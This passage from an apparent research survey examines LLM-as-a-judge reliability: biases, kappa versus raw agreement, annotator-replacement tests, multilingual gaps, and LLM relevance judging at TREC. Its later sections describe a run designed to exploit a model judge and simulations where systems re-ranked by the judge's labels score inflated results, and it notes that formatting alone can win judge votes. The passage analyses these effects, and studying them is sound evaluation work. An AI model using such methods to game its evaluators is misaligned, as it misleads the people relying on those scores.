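The measured position bias can also depend on the test. Soumik found almost none in Gemini 2.5 Flash, using pairs of identical answers. Even the 2023 judges recognised identical answers as ties, so that test is too easy to reveal much. The audit is better evidence about ordinary use because it used real pairs of different answers.

The audit is less convincing on length bias. Norman and colleagues calculated the correlation between the difference in the answers' lengths and the judge's verdict, and found values below 0.011 for all 21 judges. But longer answers may also be better or worse, and this calculation doesn't separate length from quality. Soumik separated them by padding answers without adding facts. Llama 3.3 70B preferred the longer version 44 percentage points more often than the shorter one, although its correlation in the audit was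 only 0.001. Norman and colleagues warn against concluding that length bias has disappeared, because they used one prompt and one measure.

The audit didn't test formatting, which had a larger effect in Soumik's experiments. In 30 pairs of answers with the same content, four of Soumik's five judges chose the version with headings, bullets and bold type over plain prose 73% to 97% of the time, while two human readers chose it 57% of the time. Two readers are too few to establish what people prefer, but a developer could plausibly gain votes from these judges by changing only the formatting.

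### Why raw agreement and kappa are so far apart

The audit's headline result is that raw agreement exceeds kappa by 34 to 41 points on MT-Bench. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures are 0.849 and 0.511. If both covered the same items, chance agreement would have to be

p_e = (0.849 − 0.511) / (1 − 0.511) ≈ 0.69

A chance agreement of 0.69 is implausibly high. With two equally common labels, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa would be about 0.70. Norman and colleagues suggest a chance level of about one third, because MT-Bench has three labels (A, B and tie), but this would raise kappa to 0.77. For chance agreement to reach 0.69 with two labels, the judge and the people would both have to pick A, or both pick B, about 81% of the time. The human labels are much more evenly split. In Soumik's random sample of 400 MT-Bench votes, people chose A 158 times, B 145 times and a tie 97 times.

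The explanation is almost certainly that the two figures cover different sets of comparisons. Norman and colleagues follow the 2023 study in leaving human ties out of raw agreement, but their definition of kappa does not exclude them, and their appendix lists all three labels for the 2,391 items.

A rough reconstruction supports this. It assumes that people declare ties on 24% of pairs, as in Soumik's sample, and that the judge agrees with them on 84.9% of the rest. It also assumes that the judge declares ties on a fifth of the pairs that people tied, and on no others. The judge then agrees with people on 69% of all pairs. Chance agreement is about 37%, so kappa is 0.51, which matches the published value.

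Soumik's results allow a more direct check, because both figures in that study include ties and all five of its judges appear in the audit.

| Judge | Norman and colleagues: raw agreement, human ties excluded | Norman and colleagues: kappa | Soumik: raw agreement, ties included | Soumik: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.829 | 0.447 | 0.660 | 0.455 |
| GPT-4o | 0.832 | 0.451 | 0.650 | 0.440 |
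| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.841 | 0.465 | 0.650 | 0.440 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.825 | 0.437 | 0.635 | 0.416 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.843 | 0.440 | 0.580 | 0.358 |

The kappas are close in the two studies for every judge except Claude Sonnet 4, which scored lower in Soumik's. For all five judges, the gap between raw agreement and kappa is much smaller when both figures include ties, falling on average from 38.6 points to 21.3. Ties therefore explain about 17 points of the gap, and chance agreement explains the rest. Norman and colleagues are right that 85% raw agreement gives too favourable an impression of a judge, and their kappas appear sound, but they attribute the whole gap to chance agreement.

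The same reasoning explains why the gap is smaller on the other benchmarks. When two labels are equally common, the gap between raw agreement and kappa equals the share of items on which the raters disagree. A judge that is right 96% of the time should have a gap of four points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's gap on JudgeBench is 12 points, and its kappa is lower than Claude Opus 4.6's even though its raw agreement is higher. Both results would make sense if Gemini declared ties on about 5% of the items and these counted as errors in kappa but were excluded from raw agreement.

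How an evaluator handles difficult cases can change the result more than the choice of judge does. GPT-4o agrees with people on 65% of MT-Bench votes in Soumik's study and on 83% in the audit. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) kept only the 1,132 of 1,814 items on which the human votes were unanimous, and GPT-4o agreed with those votes about 86% of the time. The studies used different prompts, but most of the difference between 65% and 86% probably comes from the choice of items.

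Other data show how much ties can matter. *ReFigBench* (2026) tests how well AI systems rebuild scientific figures as editable slides. Its judge matched 72% of the human votes that named a winner, but only 51% to 53% of all votes when ties counted as a third label, with kappas of 0.25 to 0.28. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that the median pair of chatbots in Chatbot Arena tied in 11% of votes, rising to 21% for closely matched pairs. Leaving out ties therefore removes many of the close comparisons, where developers most need help.

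Prompts also affect how often a judge declares a tie. With Soumik's simplest prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 declared ties on 24% of pairs, the same rate as people, but often on different pairs. Its kappa was only 0.36. When the prompt asked for step-by-step analysis, ties fell to 4% and kappa rose to 0.45. Parties who want to share a judge need to agree on when it may declare a tie and how ties count in the final score.

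### Correct answers and preferences

People agree with each other on MT-Bench no better than a kappa of about 0.5. In the 2023 study, two experts agreed 63% to 67% of the time with ties included. If chance agreement was about one third, their kappa was between 0.44 and 0.51, close to that of the best judges in the audit. Haldar and Hockenmaier measured agreement among people on MT-Bench with Krippendorff's alpha and found a value of 0.478. Alpha is related to kappa, but it can handle more than two raters and can count a tie against a win as a partial disagreement.

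Newer judges show the same pattern. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026) had six people and six models compare 120 pairs of answers. They then left out one person, who agreed with the others less than the others agreed among themselves. In 63% of the cases where two of the remaining five disagreed, one had declared a tie and the other had picked a winner. The best model scored 0.316 on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for such cases. The five people scored between 0.299 and 0.407 when the researchers compared each with the other four.

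So the low kappas on MT-Bench are weak evidence that the judges are bad. MT-Bench also can't show whether a judge is better than an ordinary rater, since even a judge with excellent taste would disagree with many of the votes. This probably explains why MT-Bench barely separates 21 judges that differ so much on JudgeBench.

The evidence for strong judges is much better where one answer is objectively correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were right on about 96% of JudgeBench items and changed their verdicts on about 2% when the answers swapped places. JudgeBench is small, and a 4% error rate could still matter in a close contest. But the result is a large improvement on 2023, when wrong answers could mislead GPT-4 on elementary arithmetic problems that it could solve by itself. The result applies only to the best judges, since GPT-4o was right on 67% of the items. Vendors may also have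 changed the models since the spring of 2026.

A shared judge for questions with objectively correct answers is therefore a realistic goal, provided the parties choose it with a test like JudgeBench. For preferences, the evidence shows that a good judge agrees with people about as often as they agree with one another. Such a judge is useful for estimating which of two chatbots most people would prefer, because individual disagreements can average out over many questions. Its verdict is a weak basis for settling a dispute about a single answer, since another reasonable person would reach a different verdict about a third of the time.

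## Agreement task by task, and a test for replacing human annotators

The evidence from MT-Bench concerns one task, choosing the better of two chatbot answers. Evaluators also use model judges to rate translations, check summaries against their sources and flag unsafe replies. A judge that agrees well with people on one task may do no better than chance on another, so evaluators have to decide task by task whether a model can replace human annotators.

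### How much agreement varies between tasks

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) made the widest comparison in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* They built JUDGE-BENCH from 20 existing datasets containing more than 70,000 items that people had rated. It is unrelated to the JudgeBench that Norman and colleagues used. The items include human language, such as telephone conversations, and machine output, such as translations, summaries and worked solutions to mathematics problems. Eleven models rated the items, using the human raters' original instructions where these were available.

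The researchers used Cohen's kappa where raters chose a category and Spearman's coefficient where they gave a grade. The table covers the six models that returned a usable verdict at least 98% of the time. The human ceiling here is the agreement between individual raters and their combined verdict, which cannot be calculated for some datasets.

| What people judged | Measure | GPT-4o | Range across six models | Human ceiling |
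|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following an instruction (LLMBar) | kappa | 0.84 | 0.54 to 0.84 | – |
| Steps in mathematics solutions (ROSCOE-GSM8K) | Spearman | 0.82 | 0.68 to 0.83 | – |
| Machine-written recipes | Spearman | 0.78 | 0.32 to 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Factual consistency of summaries (QAGS) | kappa | 0.72 | 0.13 to 0.72 | 0.74 |
| English–German translation (WMT 2020) | Spearman | 0.63 | 0.20 to 0.63 | 0.81 |
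| Chatbot conversation (Topical Chat) | kappa | 0.05 | −0.03 to 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Safety of medical replies | kappa | 0.01 | −0.03 to 0.01 | – |
| Safety of chatbot replies (DICES-990) | kappa | −0.24 | −0.24 to −0.09 | 0.27 |

GPT-4o averaged a kappa of 0.28 and a Spearman coefficient of 0.50 over all the datasets, but its results varied widely between tasks. It came close to the human ceiling on summaries and exceeded it on recipes, but it barely beat chance on chatbot conversation, where people agreed fairly well with each other.

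Even where agreement is high, it depends on which answers are judged. On a harder version of the instruction-following dataset, which contains bad answers that look good on the surface, kappa fell from 0.84 to 0.58 for GPT-4o and from 0.72 to 0.20 for Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model. High agreement on ordinary answers is therefore little protection against a developer who writes answers to score well with the judge.

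Agreement was lowest on the safety tasks. Models sometimes refused to give a verdict on sensitive text, and the researchers replaced each refusal with a random label. Random labels pull kappa towards zero but not below it, so the negative values suggest that the models also applied the safety labels differently from the raters.

These models are old, and newer ones have improved on some tasks more than others. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) replaced one of three human ratings with a model's and measured how agreement within the group changed. On SummEval, a well-known set of summaries, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro raised agreement from 0.60 to 0.65. GPT-4o's scores on the same summaries in JUDGE-BENCH had correlated only weakly with people's. On a smaller DICES dataset about safety, agreement fell from 0.20 to 0.14 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and to 0.16 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

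Bavaresco and colleagues also found that every model agreed better with non-experts than with experts on graded tasks. They suggest that non-experts may rely on surface features that models pick up easily. But the experts and non-experts mostly rated different datasets, so the difference could come from the tasks. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) offers a better comparison because its human raters all scored the same 1,600 summaries. On this task at least, the seven open-weight judges were closer to the experts. Their quality estimates had a rank correlation of 0.69 with those from the three experts alone, but 0.41 with those from the experts and five crowdworkers together.

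The same problem affects another JUDGE-BENCH finding, that models agreed better with people about human language than about machine-generated text. This might show a bias towards machine output, as the researchers suggest, or the machine-generated datasets might have called for harder judgments. Either explanation is a reason not to rely on results from human-written text when choosing a model to grade chatbots.

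No model did best on every quality. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 led on acceptability and verbosity, and two Mixtral models led on coherence and consistency. This is further evidence against using one judge for every kind of evaluation.

### Judges that agree with people more than people do

Some of the same models score far higher when they have a reference answer. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 models on 1,994 answers to mostly factual questions. Three experts and each model compared every answer with a reference and judged it right, partly right or wrong. Mixtral 8x22B had a kappa of 0.813, up from an average of 0.24 in JUDGE-BENCH, and Llama 3.1 70B had 0.798, up from 0.28. The experts' average kappa with one another was 0.801. Since the models were the same, most of the improvement must come from the task and the clearer human labels.

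Han and colleagues first required a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 between a judge's scores and the experts' average. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and 36 models met the requirement. The researchers then compared each judge's kappa with the experts' own:

z = (κ_judge − μ_human) / σ_human

κ_judge is the judge's average kappa with the three experts, and μ_human and σ_human are the mean and standard deviation of the experts' kappas with one another. The researchers called a judge "human-like" if z lay between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if it was above 1. Twenty-three models were human-like and four were super-consistent.

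A judge is "super-consistent" if it agrees with people more than they agree with one another, whether or not it repeats its own verdicts. Han and colleagues say this could come from either greater reliability or oversimplified judgments. A perfect judge would also be super-consistent. If two experts each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are independent, they agree with each other 82% of the time, but each agrees with a judge that never errs 90% of the time. So for factual questions, an evaluator has no obvious reason to prefer a human-like judge.

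The split between human-like and super-consistent models also depends on small differences. GPT-4.5, with a kappa of 0.806, counted as human-like, while the open-weight Bagel 34B, with 0.804, counted as super-consistent, because the human baseline shifted slightly with each judge. Moving the cut-off from 1 to 1.5 would empty the super-consistent group. Although the study is good evidence that half the models could do this task about as well as an expert, its evidence that those models fall into two kinds is weak.

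### The alternative annotator test

A researcher cannot tell from a kappa of 0.6 whether to hire another annotator or use a model. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) introduces a statistical test that gives a yes-or-no answer on whether a model can replace human annotators. The test requires at least three human annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items that several of them have labelled.

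The researcher leaves out one annotator and compares that person and the model with everyone else. For each item, the researcher counts how many of the remaining people chose the same label as the model, and how many chose the same label as the absent annotator. Whichever has more matches gets a point, and both get one if they tie. For numerical ratings, distance from the other ratings replaces the count of matches. Let ρ_f be the share of items on which the model gets a point and ρ_h the annotator's share. The model beats that annotator if a t-test shows, beyond reasonable chance, that

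ρ_f > ρ_h − ε

The allowance ε reflects the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 when the model would replace crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. The researcher repeats the comparison for each annotator, then applies the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction to limit false wins from running several tests. The winning rate, ω, is the share of annotators the model beats, and the model passes if ω is at least 0.5.

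Suppose three trained annotators, Ana, Ben and Chloe, label 100 replies as helpful or unhelpful. Ana calls one reply helpful, while Ben, Chloe and the model call it unhelpful. If the researcher leaves out Ana, the model matches both remaining annotators and Ana matches neither, so the model gets the point. If the researcher leaves out Ben, the model and Ben both match Chloe but not Ana, so they tie. Leaving out Chloe also produces a tie.

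Now suppose that Ana is alone in disagreeing with the model on 14 replies, Ben on 8 and Chloe on 4, and that all three disagree with it on another 12. With three people and two labels, every other reply is a tie. At ε = 0.15, the results are:

| Annotator left out | Model closer | Annotator closer | Tied | p-value | Model wins after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 14 | 12 | 74 | 0.0006 | Yes |
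| Ben | 8 | 12 | 80 | 0.008 | Yes |
| Chloe | 4 | 12 | 84 | 0.039 | No |

The correction compares the p-values, from smallest to largest, with limits of about 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. Chloe's comparison would have counted as a win on its own at the usual 5% level, but its p-value is above the stricter limit. The winning rate is 2/3, so the model passes, even though it contradicted all three people on 12 replies.

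This result depends on the allowance, ε. With the same labels, the model would beat none of the three annotators if they were crowdworkers (ε = 0.1) and all of them if they were experts (ε = 0.2). The test is therefore most lenient where human judgment is most expensive, which makes sense for a researcher on a budget but less so for someone whose work a shared judge will grade. Parties who wanted to use the test to approve a common judge would have to fix ε before seeing the labels.

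### Results of the test and the limits of a pass

Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. With a plain prompt, at least one model passed the test on eight of them. Adding four worked examples to the prompt let two models pass on SummEval as well. No model passed on MT-Bench.

Whether a model passes the test depends as much on the human annotators as on the model. GPT-4o failed on MT-Bench, where it matched the majority label on 68% of items, but passed on a dataset about how pairs of words are related, where it matched only 38%. The word-pair task had 16 categories, and the crowdworkers agreed with one another just 33% of the time. Results also varied within a dataset. On photographs of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on colour but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders.

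A model can fail the test simply because each person labelled too few items. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people rated only ten pairs each, so the test for each person had too little data and the winning rate was uninformative. The researchers instead reported the average ρ_f across annotators, which Calderon and colleagues recommend for comparing judges.

Omar and colleagues, including all three creators of the original test, designed AltRA-Test for such data. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items with three human labels each, replaces one label with the model's and recalculates agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. The model passes if the evidence rules out a rise in disagreement of more than 10%. With a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35%).

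The newest models still failed on some tasks where people agreed strongly. On a dataset about loneliness, human agreement was 0.90, but substituting Gemini 3.1 Pro for one person reduced it to 0.57. No model passed on that dataset or on the ones about persuasion and hate speech. Every model passed on restaurant reviews.

There is some direct evidence that passing the test corresponds to accuracy. Omar and colleagues could check accuracy on one image dataset because it has independent reference labels. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average annotator passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. However, most judging tasks have no such labels, and comparing a model with people cannot reveal a mistaken belief they share.

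The result also depends on who the annotators are. In simulations, a model that followed the views of a larger group usually passed, even when a smaller group disagreed. Omar and colleagues suggest testing each group separately if the model is meant to represent all of them. When agreement among the human annotators was below 0.1, even a model that answered at random could pass, so they advise against using the test when agreement is below 0.2.

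Trying many judges makes it more likely that at least one will pass. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) applied the original test to the marking of students' answers in economics and medicine. At least one combination of model and prompt passed for 90 of the 103 marking criteria, but only 42% of the 5,787 combinations passed. With about 56 attempts per criterion, some of the best results are probably partly due to luck. The test corrects for comparing a judge with several annotators, but not for searching through many judges. Anyone who picks a judge this way should test it again on new items.

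A judge that passes the test may also make errors where people would not think to look. Cong and colleagues measured how far the ratings of each summary were from those predicted by its overall quality and the raters' strictness, with large gaps marking cases that are hard to judge. Difficulty for people was almost unrelated to difficulty for the 17 open-weight models (rank correlation 0.09). The models had more trouble with factual consistency, and people had more with coherence. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, so stronger judges may differ less from people. But an evaluator who sends human reviewers only the cases that people find difficult could miss many of a judge's errors.

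### When more than one rating is defensible

Human annotators are themselves inconsistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether verdicts stayed the same when the two answers swapped places. On complex tasks, people contradicted themselves on as many as 33% of pairs. The best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, did so in nearly a quarter of difficult cases.

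Some of this inconsistency may be carelessness, but a rater can also think that two labels are reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. It arises when an item lacks context or when the instructions leave a word such as "toxic" vague. Unlike disagreement between raters, it can occur within a single rater, and a form that accepts only one answer doesn't record it.

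Suppose 100 people rate an insult that might be a joke between friends. Forty think only "toxic" is reasonable, 30 think only "not toxic" is, and 30 would accept either. If everyone who would accept either label chooses "not toxic" when they have to pick one, that label wins by 60 to 40, even though 70 people would accept "toxic". Scored against that label, a judge model that rates like the group but chooses "toxic" in doubtful cases will be wrong, while a model that fails to detect the insult will be right.

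More raters would not solve the problem. The same 60–40 split could come from 60 people who firmly reject "toxic". Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how people choose, single-choice answers reveal which labels people find acceptable only if the task has an option for every case, such as "maybe" with clear instructions on when to use it. Otherwise, infinitely many patterns of opinion fit the same votes.

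They tested the consequences with eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. Each model answered every item ten times, both by choosing a single label and by listing all the labels it considered reasonable. The models differed widely in how they chose a single label when more than one seemed reasonable. On one fluency task, the chance that a model that had answered "no" would also list "yes" as reasonable ranged from 10% to 53%.

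The method of comparison could greatly affect which judge was chosen. On toxicity, when the researchers compared single choices, as is usual, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of eight models and Mistral Small seventh. When they took all acceptable labels into account, Mistral Small was the best judge, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's. The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* adds a ninth model and puts the largest loss at 31%.

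These figures are worst cases, and they depend on an assumption about how often raters would accept more than one label. The datasets contained only single human choices, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated the other labels that raters might have accepted, using a range of values based on the models' behaviour. Nobody has shown that people are in doubt on these tasks as often as the larger values imply. The ranking of judges did not always change, and comparing the full spread of human votes instead of the majority label kept the loss small when doubt was rare. However, the argument does not depend on the simulation, and it also applies to the alternative annotator test because that test normally uses single choices.

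The remedies take fairly little effort. Evaluators can add a "maybe" or "tie" option, or ask people to mark every label they would accept. Those who already have single-choice data can collect both kinds of answer on about 100 items, which recovered most of the benefit in the experiments. Allowing several labels could also help parties who share a judge but need to make different decisions. If the judge reported every label that could reasonably apply, a children's website could remove anything that might be toxic and a discussion forum could keep it, and neither would have to dispute the judge's output.

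### Languages other than English

Most of this evidence comes from English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews how researchers use LLM judges in other languages, including low-resource languages, which have little labelled data for training and testing models. The reviewers searched a large archive of language research and found 650 papers that mentioned LLM judges. Only 49 of these also mentioned low-resource or multilingual work, and 33 of those 49 used a model to evaluate output.

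| How the 33 papers checked their judge | Papers |
|---|---|
| Compared it with human or reference labels in at least one language | 23 |
| Checked only whether its verdicts were consistent | 2 |
| Made no direct check | 8 |

The 70% that made a comparison is well above the 37% that Yang and colleagues found among text-generation papers with a judge. Part of the difference is probably due to the search, which selected papers that mention judges in the title or abstract, and these are more likely to study judges. The 70% also includes papers that checked their judge in only one of several languages. One team built a judge of dialogue in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English.

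Three of the eight papers with no check used judges on low-resource languages. One relied on GPT-4o alone to grade Nepali text and justified this by citing earlier work on the model's language coverage. Another used three models to score answers in Yorùbá, and the third treated a judge's preferences as correct labels across 18 languages.

The studies that did test judges in such languages found weaker results. According to the review, Watts and colleagues found that the judge agreed less with people when it scored single answers, particularly in Bengali and Odia, and when answers depended on local culture. Hada and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to give high scores when people disagreed, especially in lower-resource languages and those with non-Latin scripts. Fu and Liu reported an average Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, of only about 0.3 across 25 languages. That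 figure measures the judges' consistency, not their accuracy. Consistency was also worst in low-resource languages, and neither larger models nor multilingual training reliably improved it.

The archive snapshot dates from November 2025, and 26 of the 33 papers used GPT models that newer ones have since surpassed. Current judges may well be better in Bengali or Yorùbá, but we can't tell from these papers by how much. Many languages have no earlier results to update, because the 33 papers include no Indigenous American or Pacific Island languages and only three from sub-Saharan Africa. The reviewers recommend comparing a judge with people on a representative sample in each language where it will be used, and recording who those people are, since raters unfamiliar with a dialect can misjudge text written in it. A shared judge that passes this check in English would still need a separate one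 for every other language in which it is used.

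## Search engine evaluation: a field that already relied on shared judgments

Search researchers have shared reference grades since the early 1990s through the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which NIST runs. People grade documents once, and researchers then score search systems against those grades for years. When a language model replaced the graders in a 2024 experiment, the overall ranking of systems changed little. The model-based and human-based rankings matched less well among the best systems, and they no longer matched at the very top in a simulation where every system used the judge's own labels.

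### How TREC builds a common reference

A TREC test collection consists of documents, topics (statements of what somebody wants to find) and relevance judgments, which record how well each document answers each topic. Soboroff and Awad (2026), in *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference*, describe how NIST builds these collections. Teams run their search systems on the topics and submit ranked lists of documents, called runs. NIST merges the top results from many runs into a pool. Assessors, most of them retired intelligence analysts, grade every document in the pool, and documents outside the pool count as irrelevant.

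A program then scores each run. One common measure is nDCG@k, which rewards a system for putting the best documents near the top of its first k results:

DCG@k = Σ g_i / log₂(i + 1), summed over ranks i = 1 to k

Here g_i is the grade of the document at rank i. A document with grade 3 adds 3 points in first place but only 1.5 in third. Dividing a ranking's DCG by the DCG of the best possible order gives nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1.

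Because NIST keeps the judgments, a researcher can score a new system years later without hiring anyone to grade documents. The new system may find good documents that nobody graded, but this had little effect on scores in the early collections. Zobel rescored each run in one of them without the relevant documents that only that run had found. Those documents had raised a run's score by an average of 0.5%, and by 3.5% at most. The method becomes less fair when the pool of graded documents is very small compared with the collection.

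TREC meets all three requirements of a shared judgment baseline, since researchers use the same judgments, the judgments stay fixed and the field accepts them. The field accepts them even though assessors disagree with one another, and with themselves at different times, because comparisons between systems stay stable when the assessor changes. But TREC provides a fixed list of judgments, whereas a model judge is a procedure that can grade something new. This difference matters more now that search systems write answers. Two systems can return the same document, but they rarely write the same answer, so grades for old answers can't be reused for new ones.

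### Replacing the assessors with a model

Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, says that grading a typical track (TREC's term for each of its tasks) takes about six contractors two to four weeks. Farzi, Hagen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Judge*, put the cost of a large campaign at tens of thousands of dollars.

Microsoft has used language models for most of its offline measurements of the Bing search engine since late 2022. *UMBRELA* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) introduced an open-source version of Bing's method. It uses GPT-4o to grade a passage against a query, from 0 (nothing to do with the query) to 3 (dedicated to the query and containing at least part of an answer). The prompt instructs the model to consider what the searcher probably wants, how well the passage matches that and how trustworthy the passage is.

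The same group, joined by Soboroff and others, reported the main test in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024). It took place at TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches for documents and then writes an answer based on them. The test covered only the search stage. Nineteen teams submitted 77 runs on 301 topics, which the organisers had taken from recent Bing searches so that no model could have seen the grades in training. They tried four ways of grading:

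| Grading condition | Topics |
|---|---|
| Assessors alone | 27 |
| Assessors, after UMBRELA removed passages it graded 0 | 29 |
| Assessors correcting UMBRELA's grades | 30 |
| UMBRELA alone | 301 |

For the 27 topics that the assessors graded alone, the researchers ranked the runs once by the assessors' grades and once by UMBRELA's. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation based on pairs of runs. In the table, Recall@100 is the share of all relevant passages that appear in a system's first hundred results.

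| Measure | τ with scores averaged over the topics | Average τ for a single topic |
|---|---|---|
| nDCG@20 | 0.890 | 0.553 |
| nDCG@100 | 0.944 | 0.767 |
| Recall@100 | 0.929 | 0.829 |

A τ of 0.890 means that the two rankings disagree on about one pair of systems in 18. On a single topic, they disagree on more than one pair in five. UMBRELA is therefore much better at comparing systems across many topics than on a single one.

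Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA can replace assessors for ranking systems. They also found no clear benefit from having people and the model work together, but this finding is weak. The mixed conditions used different topics from the fully manual condition, and this difference could have lowered their correlation with the manual results. UMBRELA graded the same topics as the assessors, which gave it an advantage over the mixed conditions.

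### How rankings can match when labels differ

UMBRELA was more lenient than the assessors. On the 27 topics, the assessors gave one of the top two grades to an average of 84 passages per topic, while UMBRELA gave one to 110. The assessors sometimes made mistakes. For a query about cancer rates on the east coast, one assessor gave the top grade to a passage about people of Eastern European descent. UMBRELA graded the passage 0.

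Suppose ten search systems each return 100 passages, and a system's score is the number of its passages judged relevant. A lenient model accepts every passage that the assessors accept, plus some that they reject. This leniency does not affect the ranking if it raises every system's score by a similar amount.

| System | Relevant according to assessors | Extra passages the model accepts | Relevant according to the model |
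|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 9 | 79 |
| B | 68 | 13 | 81 |
| C | 66 | 17 | 83 |
| D to J | 50 down to 20, in steps of 5 | 20 up to 32, in steps of 2 | 70 down to 52, in steps of 3 |

The model's judgments differ from the assessors' on 221 of the 1,000 passages. The model still puts 42 of the 45 pairs of systems in the right order, so τ is (42 − 3)/45 = 0.87. But the three errors reverse the order of the best three systems, ranking C first. Easy comparisons between strong and weak systems keep τ high, although a researcher with a promising new system usually cares about the close comparisons.

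Real data show a similar gap between agreement on labels and agreement on rankings. In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) compared UMBRELA's labels with assessors' on five years of an earlier TREC track, with passages classed as relevant or irrelevant. Kappa was only 0.42 to 0.50. For system rankings, τ was 0.85 to 0.95 on a measure that uses the first hundred results, but 0.77 to 0.87 on one that depends only on where the first relevant passage appears. The choice of measure also mattered in earlier studies of Brazilian Portuguese collections, where, according to *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026), model labels gave rankings similar to people's on nDCG but not on precision or recall in the first ten results.

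*LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) examines the top of the TREC 2024 ranking. The τ between the human assessors' ranking and UMBRELA's was about 0.85 among the best 60 systems but 0.51 among the best 20, which means that they ordered about a quarter of the pairs of systems in the top 20 differently. UMBRELA's top system came fifth under the assessors, and the assessors' top system came sixth under UMBRELA.

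Some of this disagreement must be noise. Closely matched systems are hard for any judge to rank, and 27 topics is a small sample. A second team of assessors might also have disagreed with the first about the top systems. No second team graded the topics, so the data can't show how much of the drop is due to UMBRELA.

### The ceiling on what a judge can measure

Soboroff objects to model judgments however high the correlation. In his view, a search system and a judge do the same job, since both predict whether a document is relevant. Scoring a system against a model's labels therefore measures how closely the system resembles the model, and a system that ranks documents exactly as the model would gets a perfect score. A better system loses points when it finds good documents that the model wrongly rejects, so an improved model could score below the old one that wrote the labels.

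Soboroff acknowledges that human judgments impose the same kind of ceiling. He accepts the human ceiling because search engines are meant to extend people's ability to understand information, which makes human performance the natural ideal.

The ceiling alone does not necessarily put systems in the wrong order. It distorts rankings most when a system shares the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge's relevant-or-not labels are right 90% of the time. A perfect system would match 90% of them. A system that is right 80% of the time, with errors independent of the judge's, would match 74%, so the perfect system would still rank higher. But a system that copied the judge would match every label and rank above the perfect system, despite being wrong 10% of the time.

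A search system is much more likely to contain the popular language model that judges it than a human assessor, which no system contains. Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023) raised this worry about circularity early on in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, though their main concern was that "LLMs are not people". They suggested two possible answers to the circularity problem, that the judge might cost too much to use in a search system or that it might have information the systems lack. They noted that the first answer fails if a developer uses the judge only to re-sort a few top results. Soboroff accepts a version of the second, in which the judge learns from human judgments on the test topics.

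### When the system contains its own judge

Clarke's team tested the first defence by entering TREC 2024 with a run designed to exploit a model judge. They collected the top 20 passages from each of 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o grade them and compare the best in pairs, and ranked them accordingly. The run placed fifth by UMBRELA's judgments and 28th by the assessors'.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if everyone did something similar. They used UMBRELA's grades both to re-sort every team's results and to score them. Among the top 60 systems, τ with the assessors' ranking fell to 0.63, and among the top five it was −0.40. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 under UMBRELA's grades, but only 0.68 to 0.72 under the assessors' grades.

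This is a worst case, because every system used the exact labels that later graded it. The negative correlation is weaker evidence of the problem than the inflated scores, because the top five systems make only ten pairs, and a τ of −0.40 means that seven pairs were in the wrong order. Re-sorting probably also made the leading systems more alike, and so harder for anyone to rank.

This can happen even when developers are honest. In the simulation, re-sorting results by UMBRELA's grades also consistently improved them according to the assessors. Developers therefore have a good reason to build a model like the judge into their search engines, but doing so makes the judge's scores less trustworthy.

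Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, tested whether model judges favour systems that use language models, even when the judge and the system use different models. They compared such systems with an artificial "ideal" ranking that sorted passages by the assessors' labels. The table gives nDCG@10 on the 2019 collection.

| Ranking method | Scored with assessors' labels | Scored with Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels |
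|---|---|---|
| Ideal order, from assessors' labels | 0.892 | 0.864 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| RankT5, a smaller language model | 0.731 | 0.916 |
| BM25, a keyword method | 0.506 | 0.712 |

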